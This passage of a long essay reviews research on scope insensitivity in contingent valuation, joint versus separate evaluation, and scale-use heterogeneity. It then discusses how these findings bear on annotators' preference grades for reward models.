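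| Size of spill | Annual payment, in Norwegian kroner |
|---|---|
| Small | 1,086 |
| Medium | 1,418 |
| Large | 1,639 |
| Very large | 1,869 |

The values rise at every step. The difference between the smallest and the largest spill is statistically significant, but the differences across all four sizes, tested together, are not. Lopes and Kipperberg report an elasticity of 0.27 between the smallest and the largest spill and an average of 0.18 over all pairs. They consider both to be within the range other researchers have called adequate.

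Whether 0.27 is adequate also depends on the formula. Lopes and Kipperberg divide each change by the average of its two endpoints:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{mid}} = \frac{(W_2-W_1)/\bar{W}}{(Q_2-Q_1)/\bar{Q}}$$

This formula agrees closely with the logarithmic one for small changes. For large changes, the result barely depends on how much the size grew, because the denominator can never exceed 2. The drinking-water study scores 0.22 on the logarithmic formula and 0.60 on this one, and the same answers would still score 0.60 if the risk had risen 60,000-fold. The Norwegian figures imply that the largest spill soiled at least fifty times as much coastline as the smallest, so the logarithmic formula would give less than 0.14 instead of 0.27. The same answers can therefore pass a threshold of 0.2 under one formula and fail it under the other.

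### Do the parts add up to the whole?

A low elasticity could simply mean that people care most about the first part of a good and less about each further part. Diamond and colleagues proposed the adding-up test to allow for this. For two goods, A and B, it has four steps:

1. Ask one group what they would pay for A.
2. Tell a second group that they already have A and have paid for it, then ask what they would pay to get B as well.
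3. Ask a third group what they would pay for A and B together.
4. Check whether the first two averages add up to the third.

In symbols, the test requires

$$W(A \text{ and } B) = W(A) + W(B \mid A \text{ provided and paid for})$$

Diamond and colleagues illustrated the idea with a cup of coffee and a doughnut. Suppose the first group would pay $3 for the coffee, and the second group, who have already had and paid for the coffee, would pay another $1 for the doughnut. The third group should then offer $4 for both. The second group's answer already reflects how much they want the doughnut after a coffee and with $3 less to spend, so diminishing value, substitutes and budget limits should not make anyone fail the test.

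Few surveys provide the data for such a check. Desvousges and colleagues found only three that did, and judged the size of the response inadequate in all three. The most important was a 2009 survey by David Chapman and colleagues about pollution in an Oklahoma river and lake, because it used in-person interviews with a large random sample and passed the ordinary scope test. But it valued only a larger and a smaller programme, so Desvousges and colleagues had to infer the value of what the larger one added. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016) reply in *On the adequacy of scope test results* that this inference misreads the two scenarios, and that their survey belongs with the many others whose adequacy can't be judged this way.

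Desvousges, Mathews and Train had meanwhile run their own adding-up test on the same river and lake, described in *An Adding-up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality* (2015). They adapted Chapman's questionnaires, and Whitehead (2017) reproduces key wording from those questionnaires in *A Comment on "An Adding Up Test on Contingent Valuations"*. Under the whole programme, the state would treat the water with the chemical alum, so that the river would recover in about 10 years instead of 50 and the lake in about 20 years instead of 60. They divided this programme into four parts by changing the recovery dates. In the second part, for example, the river would recover within 10 years anyway, and the treatment would bring the lake's recovery forward from 60 years to 50. Separate groups voted for or against each part, or the whole, at a stated cost between $10 and $405.

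Respondents valued the whole programme at $201, but their values for its four parts added up to $610, about three times as much. The values of the first and fourth parts were each not statistically different from the value of the whole. Desvousges and colleagues conclude that either the survey didn't elicit truthful answers or people's true preferences don't fit standard economic theory.

Whitehead disputes both the design and the data. The second step requires that respondents valuing a later part be told they have already paid for the earlier ones, and none were. If people value the parts independently, theory predicts that the sum will exceed the whole. This objection has some force, but the survey did tell people that the earlier improvements would happen anyway, and left out only the payment. In a simulation by Desvousges and colleagues, the income lost to those payments made little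 difference. Whitehead replies that people may have a small budget for environmental causes, which the earlier payments would largely have used up. If so, a stated value may depend more on that budget than on the improvement.

His criticism of the data is more convincing. In a revised version of the comment, *A Comment on "Reply to 'On the adequacy of scope test results'"* (2017), Whitehead notes that the survey used a cheap online panel of volunteers, with only 172 people voting on the whole programme. Support for it rose from 61% at a cost of $45 to 69% at $80, which makes no sense if people were paying attention to the cost. He estimated willingness to pay from the votes in three other ways, and in two of them the gap between the parts and the whole was no longer statistically significant.

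In 2024 Whitehead conceded an error in a published version of these tests, but he maintains that the data still don't show that values fail to add up. His corrected method gives a range of $234 to $2,062 for the value of the whole programme, which includes his estimate of $1,114 for the sum of the parts. But a range that wide would be compatible with almost any result, and his best estimates still put the sum of the parts at about two and a half times the whole. The Oklahoma data are weak evidence that people's values don't add up, and are too poor to show the opposite.

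Both sides also have ties to the parties in oil-spill disputes. Exxon sponsored the bird and wilderness studies, and BP funded the 2015 adding-up test. Whitehead consulted for the State of Florida after BP's Deepwater Horizon spill.

A failure to add up may not be specific to surveys. In 1997 Bateman and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment in which people paid real money for restaurant food, and the values of the parts failed to add up to the value of the whole in three of the four tests. This weakens the claim that the failure occurs because survey questions are hypothetical, but it doesn't make the stated values more reliable, since people who value food inconsistently may well value lakes inconsistently too.

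### Why do stated values grow so slowly?

Kahneman and colleagues call their psychological explanation valuation by prototype. People asked about 200,000 drowning birds picture one exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil, and their feeling about that image determines how much they offer. The number of birds has little influence because the image is the same for 2,000 as for 200,000.

This explanation also accounts for results outside economics that neither a budget nor a badly written survey could explain. After an unpleasant experience, such as holding a hand in cold water, people's overall judgement depends on a typical moment and hardly on how long the experience lasted. Because the ending strongly influences which moment seems typical, adding a period of milder pain at the end can make the whole episode seem less bad, although it contains more pain.

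Valuation by prototype alone predicts no response to size, which doesn't fit the drinking-water or road studies. Kahneman and colleagues therefore add that people do use size when it is salient and easy to classify as large or small. The zeros in a risk of 0.0004% make it obviously tiny, but 20,000 birds and 200,000 birds both seem like a lot to someone who sees only one of the numbers. People also respond more to size when they judge several sizes in a row, because the comparison draws attention to size and gives them a standard.

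Even when people take size into account, they seem to do so in the wrong way. In unpublished experiments, Kahneman and Ritov told people that the population of a species in a nature preserve had declined by a certain percentage, varying both the species and the percentage. Some people rated how important the problem was. Others said how much of a $40 contribution to a general environmental fund they would divert to restoring the species. On both questions, a larger decline raised the answer by nearly the same amount for every species, whether or not people cared much about it.

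Suppose someone values each dolphin at 10 and each snail at 1. Saving 50 animals instead of 10 should then add 400 to the value of a dolphin programme and 40 to the value of a snail programme. But if the person adds points for size instead of multiplying by it, both programmes gain the same few points. The stated values rise with size, so they could pass a scope test, but they greatly understate the difference between a large, important improvement and a large, trivial one.

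The ratings alone wouldn't prove that people combine the two features by adding. Someone who multiplied correctly but reported the result on a logarithmic scale would produce the same pattern, since $\ln(vn) = \ln v + \ln n$. The dollar answers are harder to explain this way, although the $40 limit may have compressed them too.

Economists have several other explanations. The simplest is diminishing value, which surely explains some of the pattern, since few people want a tenth park as much as a first. But it explains the bird results poorly. If the $80 for the first 2,000 birds is a real valuation, each bird was worth 4 cents to the average respondent. The other 198,000 were worth $8 together, or about a thousandth as much each. People would have to lose nearly all interest in saving more birds after saving much less than 1% of the population.

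Budget limits are also a doubtful explanation. The amounts are small compared with income, although Randall and Hoehn argued that most of a household's income is already committed in the short run. That could explain why someone stops at $80, but it is less plausible for drinking water, where the average stated value of removing a risk hundreds of times larger was still only about $15. When Lopes and Kipperberg tried to control for budget limits in the Norwegian data by separating higher-income households, the elasticity fell slightly, from 0.27 to 0.23.

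Several studies have found that reminding respondents of substitutes hardly changes their answers, which is evidence against the explanation that people might not need every lake in a region cleaned up if they can swim in one of them. Kahneman and colleagues also object that if cleaning a few of Ontario's lakes really satisfied nearly all the public's demand for clean lakes, polluters could safely leave the rest dirty.

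There is better evidence for explanations based on survey design. Respondents may be valuing a different good from the one the researcher has in mind. People asked to pay for a habitat to protect two endangered species may reason that the three other species living there will benefit too, and so offer an amount for all five. They may also doubt that a very large programme will succeed. Carson thinks this is why people offered less to save all of Kentucky's horse farms than to save three quarters of them. In Norway, the elasticity rose from 0.27 to 0.41 after adjusting for how likely respondents thought each spill was, the largest improvement from any adjustment. A pilot survey about toxic substances in fish found no difference between a partial and a complete information programme until the researcher made the questionnaire clearer.

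Some apparent failures of values to grow with size are not errors. Lopes and Kipperberg describe a finding by Heberlein and colleagues (2005) that people could value biodiversity in their own two counties more than in a wider region, because they knew and liked the local wildlife better. Carson cites a survey about raising the water level of Mono Lake in California. People valued the first rise highly and the second even more, but they hardly valued the third, which would have toppled many of the limestone towers for which the lake is famous. These respondents were clearly paying attention to the effects of each rise, but each of them saw all three levels, and Kahneman and colleagues would expect people to do better under those conditions.

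The two sides also disagree about what counts as a change in size. Carson cites a survey on pollution in Los Angeles Harbor, in which people offered to pay more to restore four species than to restore two. Kahneman and colleagues object that the first two species were obscure fish, while the two added were the bald eagle and the peregrine falcon. People may have valued the most appealing animal on the list. To separate the two explanations, a survey would also have to ask about the birds alone. If people offered nearly as much for the eagle and the falcon as for all four species, the number of species wouldn't explain the difference.

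Better surveys can make stated values respond more to size, but there is little evidence that they make the values close to proportional. Kahneman and colleagues think it "naive" to expect small changes in method to overcome a general feature of human judgement. Their case is strongest for quantities of one thing, such as birds or deaths, when people see a single number and have nothing to compare it with. It is weaker for changes that people can picture, like the toppled towers at Mono Lake.

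### What both sides now accept

Carson readily concedes that survey answers can fail to respond to scope, and Kahneman and colleagues accept that the neglect of size is "neither universal nor absolute". Critics and defenders also agree that a statistically significant difference doesn't show that the response is large enough. Bishop, a defender of the Oklahoma survey, and Boyle accept in *On Adding-Up as a Validity Criterion for Stated-Preference Studies* (2021) that the adding-up test follows from standard theory, but they think it raises practical problems.

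Researchers still disagree about whether a low elasticity reflects what people want or how they turn a judgement into a number. An elasticity of 0.22 is compatible with both explanations. It means that people state a value only about 1.7 times as high for a programme that saves ten times as many lives. If the larger programme really is worth only 1.7 times as much to them, the stated values are correct. If it is worth ten times as much and the answers are compressed, anyone who uses them to weigh large benefits against small ones will give the large ones too little weight.

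## Does the same grade mean the same thing from one prompt to the next?

An annotator sees both of the responses she compares, so she is better placed than the shopper who heard about 2,000 drowning birds and never about 200,000. But she sees only one prompt at a time, and is never asked whether correcting a tax calculation matters more than improving a birthday message. She judges the strength of each preference separately, and training then weighs them against each other as if she had compared them. Psychologists have found that people's judgements can change a great deal when they do make such comparisons.

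### Joint and separate evaluation

Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, distinguish joint evaluation, in which people see the options side by side, from separate evaluation, in which they judge each option on its own. The two can lead to opposite preferences.

In one experiment, students imagined hiring a programmer to write in a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written only 10 but had an average of 4.9. Students who saw both candidates offered the experienced one $33,200 and the other $31,200. Among students who saw only one candidate, those who saw the experienced one offered $26,800, and those who saw the one with better grades offered $32,700. They knew what a good grade average was, but they couldn't tell whether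 70 programs was a lot without seeing someone who had written 10. An attribute that is hard to judge alone has little effect when options are evaluated separately, even if people care about it.

People who judge a thing on its own usually compare it with other things of the same kind. Kahneman and colleagues point out that people would call a bald eagle big and a subcompact car small, because they compare the eagle with birds and the car with cars. Hsee and colleagues describe a similar result, in which students thought a friend who gave them a $45 scarf was more generous than one who gave them a $55 coat. The shop's scarves cost between $5 and $50, and its coats between $50 and $500.

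### Reversals between different kinds of problem

Kahneman and colleagues tested whether this also affects judgements with higher stakes. They asked 114 people eligible for jury service to set punitive damages, which a defendant pays as punishment on top of compensation. One case was a business fraud, and in the other a faulty safety cap had led to a child being seriously hurt. Some participants judged one case and others judged both. These were the median awards:

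| Case | Judged alone | Judged together |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | $5 million | $0.5 million |
| Injured child | $2 million | $2.5 million |

Three quarters of the people who judged both cases awarded more to the injured child. Kahneman and colleagues argue that people who see only the fraud compare it with other financial wrongs, and so never consider that injuring a child is worse.

But the cases also differed in compensation. Participants heard that the court had already awarded $10 million for the fraud and $500,000 for the injury. The larger figure could have raised the punitive award for the fraud when people had no other basis for choosing an amount.

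Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2001), in *Predictably Incoherent Judgments*, removed this difference by setting compensation at $500,000 in every case. They recruited 1,035 people and used three pairs of cases, each with one physical injury and one financial loss. The median award for the injuries, averaged over the three cases, rose from $1 million when people judged them alone to $2.25 million when they had just seen a financial case. Awards for the financial cases did not change significantly. Comparison therefore probably does make the more serious kind of harm look worse. The tenfold fall in the award for fraud is less certain, because the compensation figure may explain part of it.

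The shift also appeared when participants rated how severe the punishment should be on a scale from 0 to 8. The effect can therefore occur on scales that have an upper limit and don't involve money, which makes it relevant to graded feedback.

Kahneman and Ritov found a similar reversal with seven pairs of public projects, where one project in each pair addressed an environmental problem and the other a public health problem. Some people stated what they would pay towards solving each problem. Of those who gave different amounts for the two problems in a pair, only 41% offered more for health. Other people had to choose which project to keep if the budget allowed only one, and 66% of their choices favoured health.

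In five control pairs, both problems came from the same category, and stated payments and choices favoured the same project by similar proportions. This makes it unlikely that paying and choosing always give different answers simply because they are different tasks. The control pairs also suggest that judgements made in isolation can be compared quite well within a category, but less well between categories.

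The people who stated payments saw 12 to 14 problems in one questionnaire and were told to consider each one independently. This is similar to how an annotator works through a queue of prompts. Hsee and colleagues note that judging items in sequence is partly joint evaluation, because people may remember earlier items. In this study, memory of earlier problems wasn't enough to prevent the reversal.

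Comparison can strengthen a preference instead of reversing it. In two further studies, people judged damage to coral reefs and a rise in a type of bone marrow cancer among the elderly. On a scale of importance from 0 to 6, people who saw only one problem gave the reefs a higher rating (3.78) than the cancer (3.24). People who had already seen the other problem rated the cancer higher, at 4.26 against 3.62. The amounts people said they would pay favoured the cancer even without a comparison, at $69 against $45, and comparison widened the gap to $109 against $59.

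Ratings may be more vulnerable than payments because words like "important" are relative by convention. A dollar is supposed to be worth the same in every context, so Kahneman and colleagues take the change in payments as evidence that the comparison alters the judgement itself, as well as the words people use for it. Both the meaning of "significantly better" and the judgement behind it could change from one prompt to the next.

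### A livelier poem and a corrected dose

Suppose an annotator compares two poems about autumn, one lively and one flat, and then two answers about a medicine, one with the right dose and one with ten times that dose. She could reasonably call the better response "significantly better" both times, since each difference is large for that kind of prompt. With the larger set of margins that Meta tried for Llama 2, both preferences would get a margin of 3. If she could keep only one improvement, she would surely keep the corrected dose, but the grades don't show this.

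The grades could even come out in the wrong order. The two medical answers might be identical apart from one zero. An annotator used to medical answers that differ in structure, tone and detail might see these two as nearly the same and choose "slightly better".

A simple model shows what this would do to the data. Let $d$ be the true difference in value between two responses, and let $s$ be how much responses to that kind of prompt usually differ. If annotators judge each difference relative to its kind, the strength they report is

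$$g = \frac{d}{s}$$

The values below are invented:

| Improvement | True difference $d$ | Usual difference $s$ | Reported strength $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livelier poem | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Corrected dose | 200 | 200 | 1 |
| Side effect added to a medical answer | 50 | 200 | 0.25 |

The two medical improvements are in the right ratio, four to one. But the poem now counts four times as much as the missing side effect, when it should count a twenty-fifth as much. This happens because each kind of prompt has its own unit. Dividing each annotator's values by their standard deviation wouldn't help, because the unit changes within a single annotator's work. A developer who knew $s$ for every kind of prompt could correct the values by multiplying them by $s$, but estimating $s$ would require someone to compare improvements across prompts.

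The studies of jurors and public projects did not involve model responses, so we can only infer that annotators behave this way. One experiment suggests that the problem may be less severe than the model implies. Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators how much they would pay for the better response to each of three prompts, then asked them to choose between two models that differed only on those prompts. Training on the stated amounts favoured the model the annotator preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on binary choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%.

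So strengths that people state prompt by prompt can contain useful information about trade-offs between prompts. But the experiment used money instead of grades, and the same person who valued the three improvements also made the final choice. It's easier to be consistent over three prompts than over the thousands in a training set, which different people label on different days.

Scholars also disagree about whether judgements of separate cases need to be coherent with each other. In *Is Incoherence Outrageous?*, Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues reply to critics of their work on punitive damages, including Mark Kelman, who questions the importance of coherence. Even if courts don't need coherence, it is hard to do without in a reward model, because training trades prompts off against each other.

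### Do people respond to the number and severity of errors?

If graders neglect how much is at stake, they should also respond weakly to the number and severity of errors in a response. The closest evidence comes from studies that record which response people choose but not how strongly they prefer it.

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 write both correct and deliberately flawed answers to 40 general questions. Minor errors were mostly invented names or wrong numbers. Major errors included bad advice, such as drinking ten cups of coffee a day to reduce stress. Crowd workers, and experts who all had at least a master's degree, saw two answers side by side and chose the better one or declared a tie. Wu and Aji turned the results into Elo ratings. The table gives the ratings for answers of about 100 words and the implied chance that the correct answer would beat each flawed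 one, counting a tie as half a win.

| Answer | Crowd rating | Correct answer wins | Expert rating | Correct answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | | 1162 | |
| One minor error | 1074 | 52% | 1137 | 54% |
| About three minor errors | 1032 | 58% | 1024 | 69% |
| About three major errors | 1025 | 59% | 892 | 83% |

The crowd workers hardly distinguished between minor and major errors. Translation evaluators sometimes weight each error by its severity, so three major errors lower a text's score much more than three minor ones. The crowd's penalty rose only from 59 points for minor errors to 66 for major ones, while the experts' penalty nearly doubled, from 138 to 270. Length mattered more to the crowd than accuracy did. Cutting a correct answer to about 50 words lowered its rating by 121 points, so a long answer with several major errors was rated higher than a short correct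 one.

Many crowd workers may not have noticed the errors, which is a simpler explanation for this result than insensitivity to scope. When Wu and Aji asked them to judge accuracy separately, short answers with several major errors scored 955 and short correct answers 963. Someone who had spotted the errors but thought them unimportant should still have marked those answers down for accuracy. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) hypothesises that readers are more likely to believe a claim if the text states it confidently, which could be one reason people miss errors.

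The experts' results show that people can respond to both number and severity. However, the experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 pairs, and some kinds of answer may have appeared in as few as 28 of them.

A much larger study also finds that people respond to severity, at least when errors are serious. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analysed 115,396 votes from Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous responses to their own prompts. A language model scored each response's accuracy from 0 to 10. For a user with average tastes, and with style held constant, a response that scored 10 would beat one that scored 7 only 57% of the time. A 7 would beat a 3 in 73% of cases, and a response that scored 0 would almost never win. Users therefore seem to mind large inaccuracies much more than small ones. The drop from 10 to 7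 matters less to them than a difference of one standard deviation in length, which would lead the longer response to win 60% of the time.

Fradkin and colleagues also found that accuracy had a weaker effect for prompts where the winning answers tended to be long and heavily formatted. One standard deviation in that direction multiplied the effect of an inaccuracy by 0.58. Users may care less about errors in such answers, or they may be less likely to find them. A developer would want to treat these two cases differently, because an error can still harm users who miss it.

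When people rate severity directly, their ratings depend on what they can see. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025), participants rated errors in colour and type as more severe when they had the visual context. Annotators who read a wrong dose on a screen, without any sign of what it would do to a patient, might underrate its severity for a similar reason.

### A scope test for grades

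None of these studies had separate groups of annotators rate the strength of their preference after seeing different numbers of errors. Such a test would be fairly cheap. A researcher could make versions of a correct answer with one, three and nine errors, then randomly assign each annotator to a single version. The annotator would see it next to the correct answer and rate how much better the correct answer is.

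Each error should do a known amount of harm, because an answer with nine errors isn't necessarily nine times as bad as an answer with one. If three errors already make an answer useless, six more change little. An invoice would avoid this problem if each wrong line overcharged the customer by $20. The versions with one, three and nine errors would then overcharge by $20, $60 and $180, and strength of preference should grow roughly in proportion.

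Suppose the average strength on a scale from 0 to 100 is 10 for one error and 17 for nine. The scope elasticity, the measure used in the economic studies, would be

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\ln(17/10)}{\ln(9/1)} \approx 0.24$$

This is about the same as in the drinking water study. A scale with few grades would limit the elasticity in advance. If a developer codes three grades as 1, 2 and 3, the average can at most triple, so the elasticity can't exceed 0.5 even if the annotators judge every error perfectly. The researcher should therefore test a wide numerical scale alongside the usual grades, to separate the limits of the labels from the limits of the annotators.

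If annotators' answers change little with the number of errors, they may be missing the errors or giving them too little weight. Highlighting the errors for half of the annotators would help show which. Another group could see all three versions together. If that group's answers rose much more steeply with the number of errors, judging each version alone would be part of the problem.

A researcher could test grades across prompts by putting the same kind of error, such as a wrong digit, in a quiz answer and in a drug dose, then pairing each with a correct version. One group of annotators would grade only the quiz pair and a second only the dose pair. A third group would see both pairs and also say which correction matters more. If the first two groups gave similar grades and nearly everyone in the third chose the dose, that would be direct evidence that the same grade means different things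 on different prompts.

### Do side-by-side display and written criteria already solve this?

Annotation differs from the surveys in two ways that should help. Annotators see the two responses together, and developers can give them written criteria for each grade.

Seeing the responses together makes differences between them easier to judge. Hsee and colleagues asked people to value two sets of dishes. One had 24 intact pieces, and the other had the same 24 plus seven more intact pieces and nine broken ones. People who saw only the smaller set offered more than people who saw only the larger one, but people who saw both offered more for the larger one. Similarly, an annotator may not know whether an answer with five useful suggestions is thorough until she sees one with ten. This is a good reason to prefer comparisons to single ratings within a prompt, but seeing two responses together doesn't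 show her how the difference between them compares with differences on other prompts.

Written criteria could help keep grades consistent from one prompt to the next. In another experiment by Hsee and colleagues, 294 students rated an applicant's potential from 0 to 10 based on one score from an unfamiliar exam. Some also learned the average or the range of scores.

| Information about the exam | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
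|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Average is 1,250 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| Worst is 1,100, best is 1,400 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |

When the students knew neither the average nor the range, they barely responded to the score. Knowing the average helped them tell good scores from bad ones, but not judge how good or bad a score was. When they knew the range, their ratings rose clearly with each higher score, although nobody saw more than one applicant. People can therefore be sensitive to size in separate evaluation if they know what the ends of the scale stand for.

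This is probably the best argument that careful instructions can make grades comparable, but it depends on what range the instructions describe. Hsee and colleagues note that the same difference seems larger when the stated range is narrow. If a developer writes separate criteria for poems and medical answers, each defining "significantly better" for that kind of response, the same grade will stand for a different amount of improvement in each. To make the grades comparable, the criteria would have to describe one range for all prompts. For example, they could reserve the top grade for cases where the worse response could injure someone or cost them a lot of money.

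If all prompts share a common range and there are only a few grades, nearly every preference between poems would become "slightly better", and the reward model would learn little about which improvements to a poem matter most. To avoid this, developers would need more grades, or two separate labels, one for how much better a response is for its kind and one for how much that kind of improvement matters.

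Side-by-side display can also exaggerate differences. A user normally sees only one response, and may be happy with a poem that an annotator marked down because a livelier one was next to it. They may not notice a wrong dose either, but it could still harm them. Instructions could therefore ask annotators to consider what would happen to someone who received only the worse response. That would lower the strength of preference recorded between the two poems, but not between a correct dose and a wrong one.

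## Do two people mean the same thing by the same number?

Even if a developer defines the same set of grades for every prompt, annotators may use the grades differently from one another. Survey researchers have studied this problem, called scale-use heterogeneity, in answers to questions about well-being.

### Shifters and stretchers

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, describe how each person uses a scale with two numbers, the shifter and the stretcher:

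$$\text{stated score} = \text{shifter} + \text{stretcher} \times \text{true value} + \text{error}$$

The shifter is how high a person's answers are overall, and the stretcher is how widely they spread. The average person has a shifter of 0 and a stretcher of 1. Benjamin and colleagues measure values from a centre, which they estimate at about 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. Without this centre, anyone with a large stretcher would also seem to have a low shifter.

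The table shows how four invented annotators would rate two responses with true values of 50 and 70. It leaves out error, so each rating is 60 + shifter + stretcher × (true value − 60).

| Annotator | Shifter | Stretcher | First rating | Second rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 1 | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| Generous | 10 | 1 | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Cautious | 0 | 0.5 | 55 | 65 | 10 |
| Emphatic | 0 | 1.5 | 45 | 75 | 30 |

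Here, "true value" means only the average score that people would give to the same thing. Correcting for shifters and stretchers puts everyone on the average person's scale, so any faults in that scale remain.

### Calibration questions

If one person rates their happiness at 60 and another at 80, the second may be happier or may simply give higher numbers. Benjamin and colleagues separate these explanations with calibration questions, which have the same true answer for everyone, such as how dark a circle is, how curvy a line is, or how large a region of a fictional continent is. Half of their 18 questions are vignettes, where respondents read a short description of a situation, imagine themselves in it, and rate, say, their ability to remember things.

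About 3,350 American crowd workers answered these questions and another 33 about their own well-being, all on a slider from 0 to 100. For each person, the researchers fitted a straight line relating their answers to everyone's average answers to the same questions. The line's slope estimates the stretcher, and its height at the centre gives the shifter.

People used the scale very differently. The standard deviation of the shifters was 7.9 points, and 95% of the stretchers lay between 0.4 and 1.6. Two people at the ends of that range would report the same 20-point gap as 8 points and 32 points. Age, income and religious attendance were among the traits that predicted scale use, but demographics explained only 7% of the variance in shifters and 14% in stretchers. Knowing annotators' demographics would therefore do little to correct their scores.

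A correction based on calibration questions works only if people's habits in using the scale carry over from one question to another. In a follow-up survey with 388 calibration questions on 60 topics, about three fifths of the variation in scale use was common across questions. The rest was specific to topics, so someone's ratings of circles would only partly predict how they rate poems.

Habits must also last long enough for a correction to be useful. When 2,472 of the respondents answered the original calibration questions again, typically seven weeks later, 89% of the variance in stretchers (how widely people spread their answers) had persisted, but only 55% of the variance in shifters (how high they placed them).

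After Benjamin and colleagues adjusted for both scale use and response error, the variance in well-being fell by more than half on each of four standard questions. About four fifths of the reduction came from removing response error and only one fifth from adjusting for scale use. They had to assume that errors were as large on the well-being questions as on the calibration questions. But random errors tend to cancel out over many labels, while a person's habits in using the scale affect every label they give.

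Height and weight can be used to check the method, because people can report each on a subjective scale and in ordinary units. The correction raised the standardized relationship between the two reports from 0.49 to 0.85 for height and from 0.40 to 0.91 for weight, where 1 would be a perfect match. Part of this improvement comes from removing response error.

Reviewers have praised the method but doubt that it is practical in ordinary surveys. Prati (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being"*, calls the paper "extraordinary". In his full review for The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, he points out that most surveys have room for only two or three calibration questions, and that it isn't clear how well the correction works with so few. Kaiser (2025), in the companion *Evaluation 1*, asks for more diverse and reliable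 samples and, in his full review, for direct comparisons with older corrections.

Kaiser raises further problems in *Comments on: Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (2026). The results may not hold in other countries, and shifters may change over time together with what researchers want to study. He also suggests repeating the analysis with different sets of calibration questions. Unchanged results would support the assumption that everyone perceives the questions alike.

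### Corrections without calibration questions about circles

An older method uses anchoring vignettes, which Gary King and colleagues proposed in 2004. Respondents rate themselves and several hypothetical people on the same scale. If a respondent rates a mild backache in a vignette as "severe", researchers can take that respondent's rating of their own pain less literally. The method assumes that everyone who reads a vignette imagines the same situation and judges the hypothetical person by the standards they apply to themselves.

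According to Benjamin and colleagues, the economist Angus Deaton and others doubt that people who read the same vignette imagine the same situation, because they differ in empathy and fill in missing details from their own lives. The survey gives some reason for concern, since people who gave higher ratings to the vignettes also rated their own well-being higher, with a correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.12 for the visual questions. This may be because the vignettes better capture how people use well-being scales, or because respondents project their own lives into them.

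In 2001, Rossi, Gilula and Allenby proposed a statistical model that infers each person's scale use from the survey answers themselves, so it needs no extra questions. Benjamin and colleagues object that the model does not separate scale use from real differences. A guest who gives every aspect of a hotel a 9 or 10 may be a generous rater, or may have stayed in a very good hotel.

Both objections are weaker for annotation than for surveys about people's lives. Annotators can read a model's whole response, so they have fewer details to fill in than someone imagining a stranger's backache. A developer can also ask all annotators to rate some of the same responses, which then serve as calibration questions. With these shared ratings, a statistical model like that of Rossi and colleagues has a much better chance of separating generous annotators from those who happened to see good responses.

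### Are the steps on a scale equal?

Even if everyone used a scale in exactly the same way, the step from 2 to 3 might represent a larger improvement than the step from 8 to 9. Correcting for shifters and stretchers wouldn't reveal this, because it only converts each person's answers to the average person's use of the scale.

Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, measure how unequal the steps are with a number they call $C$:

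$$C = \sqrt{\frac{\text{variance of the step sizes}}{\text{largest possible variance of the step sizes}}}$$

If all steps are equal, $C$ is 0. If a single step accounts for the entire difference between the bottom and top of the scale, $C$ is 1. They estimated it in four ways with 1,268 people in the UK:

| Method | Estimated $C$ |
|---|---|
| Tell half the respondents to treat a life satisfaction scale as linear, and compare the two halves | 0.105 |
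| Compare ratings of height with actual height | 0.111 |
| Compare ratings of weight with actual weight | 0.151 |
| Ask people to show with sliders how far apart the steps are | 0.105 |

All four methods suggest that people use scales in a mildly non-linear way, but the results differ on which steps are larger. A researcher therefore has a rough idea of how large the distortion is but doesn't know how to correct it.

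To see how much this matters, Kaiser and Lepinteur reproduced 1,610 regressions from 73 economics papers on well-being and looked for ways of respacing the scale that would change the results. Respacings with a $C$ below 0.15, which they consider plausible, could reverse the sign of 18% of the estimates, but almost none of the papers' main estimates that were statistically significant at the 5% level. If a study clearly finds that unemployment makes people less satisfied, unequal steps are unlikely to reverse that finding.

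The relative sizes of effects were much less secure. When the steps on the scale were treated as equal, unemployment lowered well-being by an average of 0.39 standard deviations and a one-unit increase in the logarithm of household income raised it by 0.16, so unemployment seems to matter about 2.4 times as much. But plausible changes to the spacing of the steps could put the average ratio across papers anywhere from about 0 to 10. Scales for trust, risk and political attitudes were at least as vulnerable to sign reversals as scales for well-being.

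Grades and ratings have the same weakness. If an annotator gives one response a 4 and another a 3, the first is better even if the steps on the scale are unequal. But the relative sizes of the steps matter for trade-offs between prompts, where this weakness is most important. Suppose the four steps on a scale from 1 to 5 have true sizes of 1.36, 1, 1 and 0.64. $C$ is then just under 0.15, which Kaiser and Lepinteur would call mild. Yet improving a response from 1 to 2 is worth more than twice as much as improving one from 4 to 5, while training on the rating gaps would treat the two improvements as equal.

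Nobody in these experiments rated model responses, so applying the results to annotation is an inference. Coding three grades as 1, 2 and 3 also assumes that the steps between them are equal. The ordinal regression of Afsharrad and colleagues relaxes this assumption by learning the thresholds between grades, but it still uses the same thresholds for everyone.

### What reaches a reward model

When one annotator rates both responses, the shifter cancels. If the responses have true values $w_1$ and $w_2$, and the annotator has shifter $a$ and stretcher $b$, the gap between the ratings is

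$$(a + bw_1 + e_1) - (a + bw_2 + e_2) = b(w_1-w_2) + (e_1-e_2)$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are errors. Apart from error, a true gap of 20 becomes 10 with a stretcher of 0.5 and 30 with a stretcher of 1.5. Losing the shifter does no harm, because scores for different prompts need a common unit but not a common zero point. The stretcher does harm because it changes the unit.

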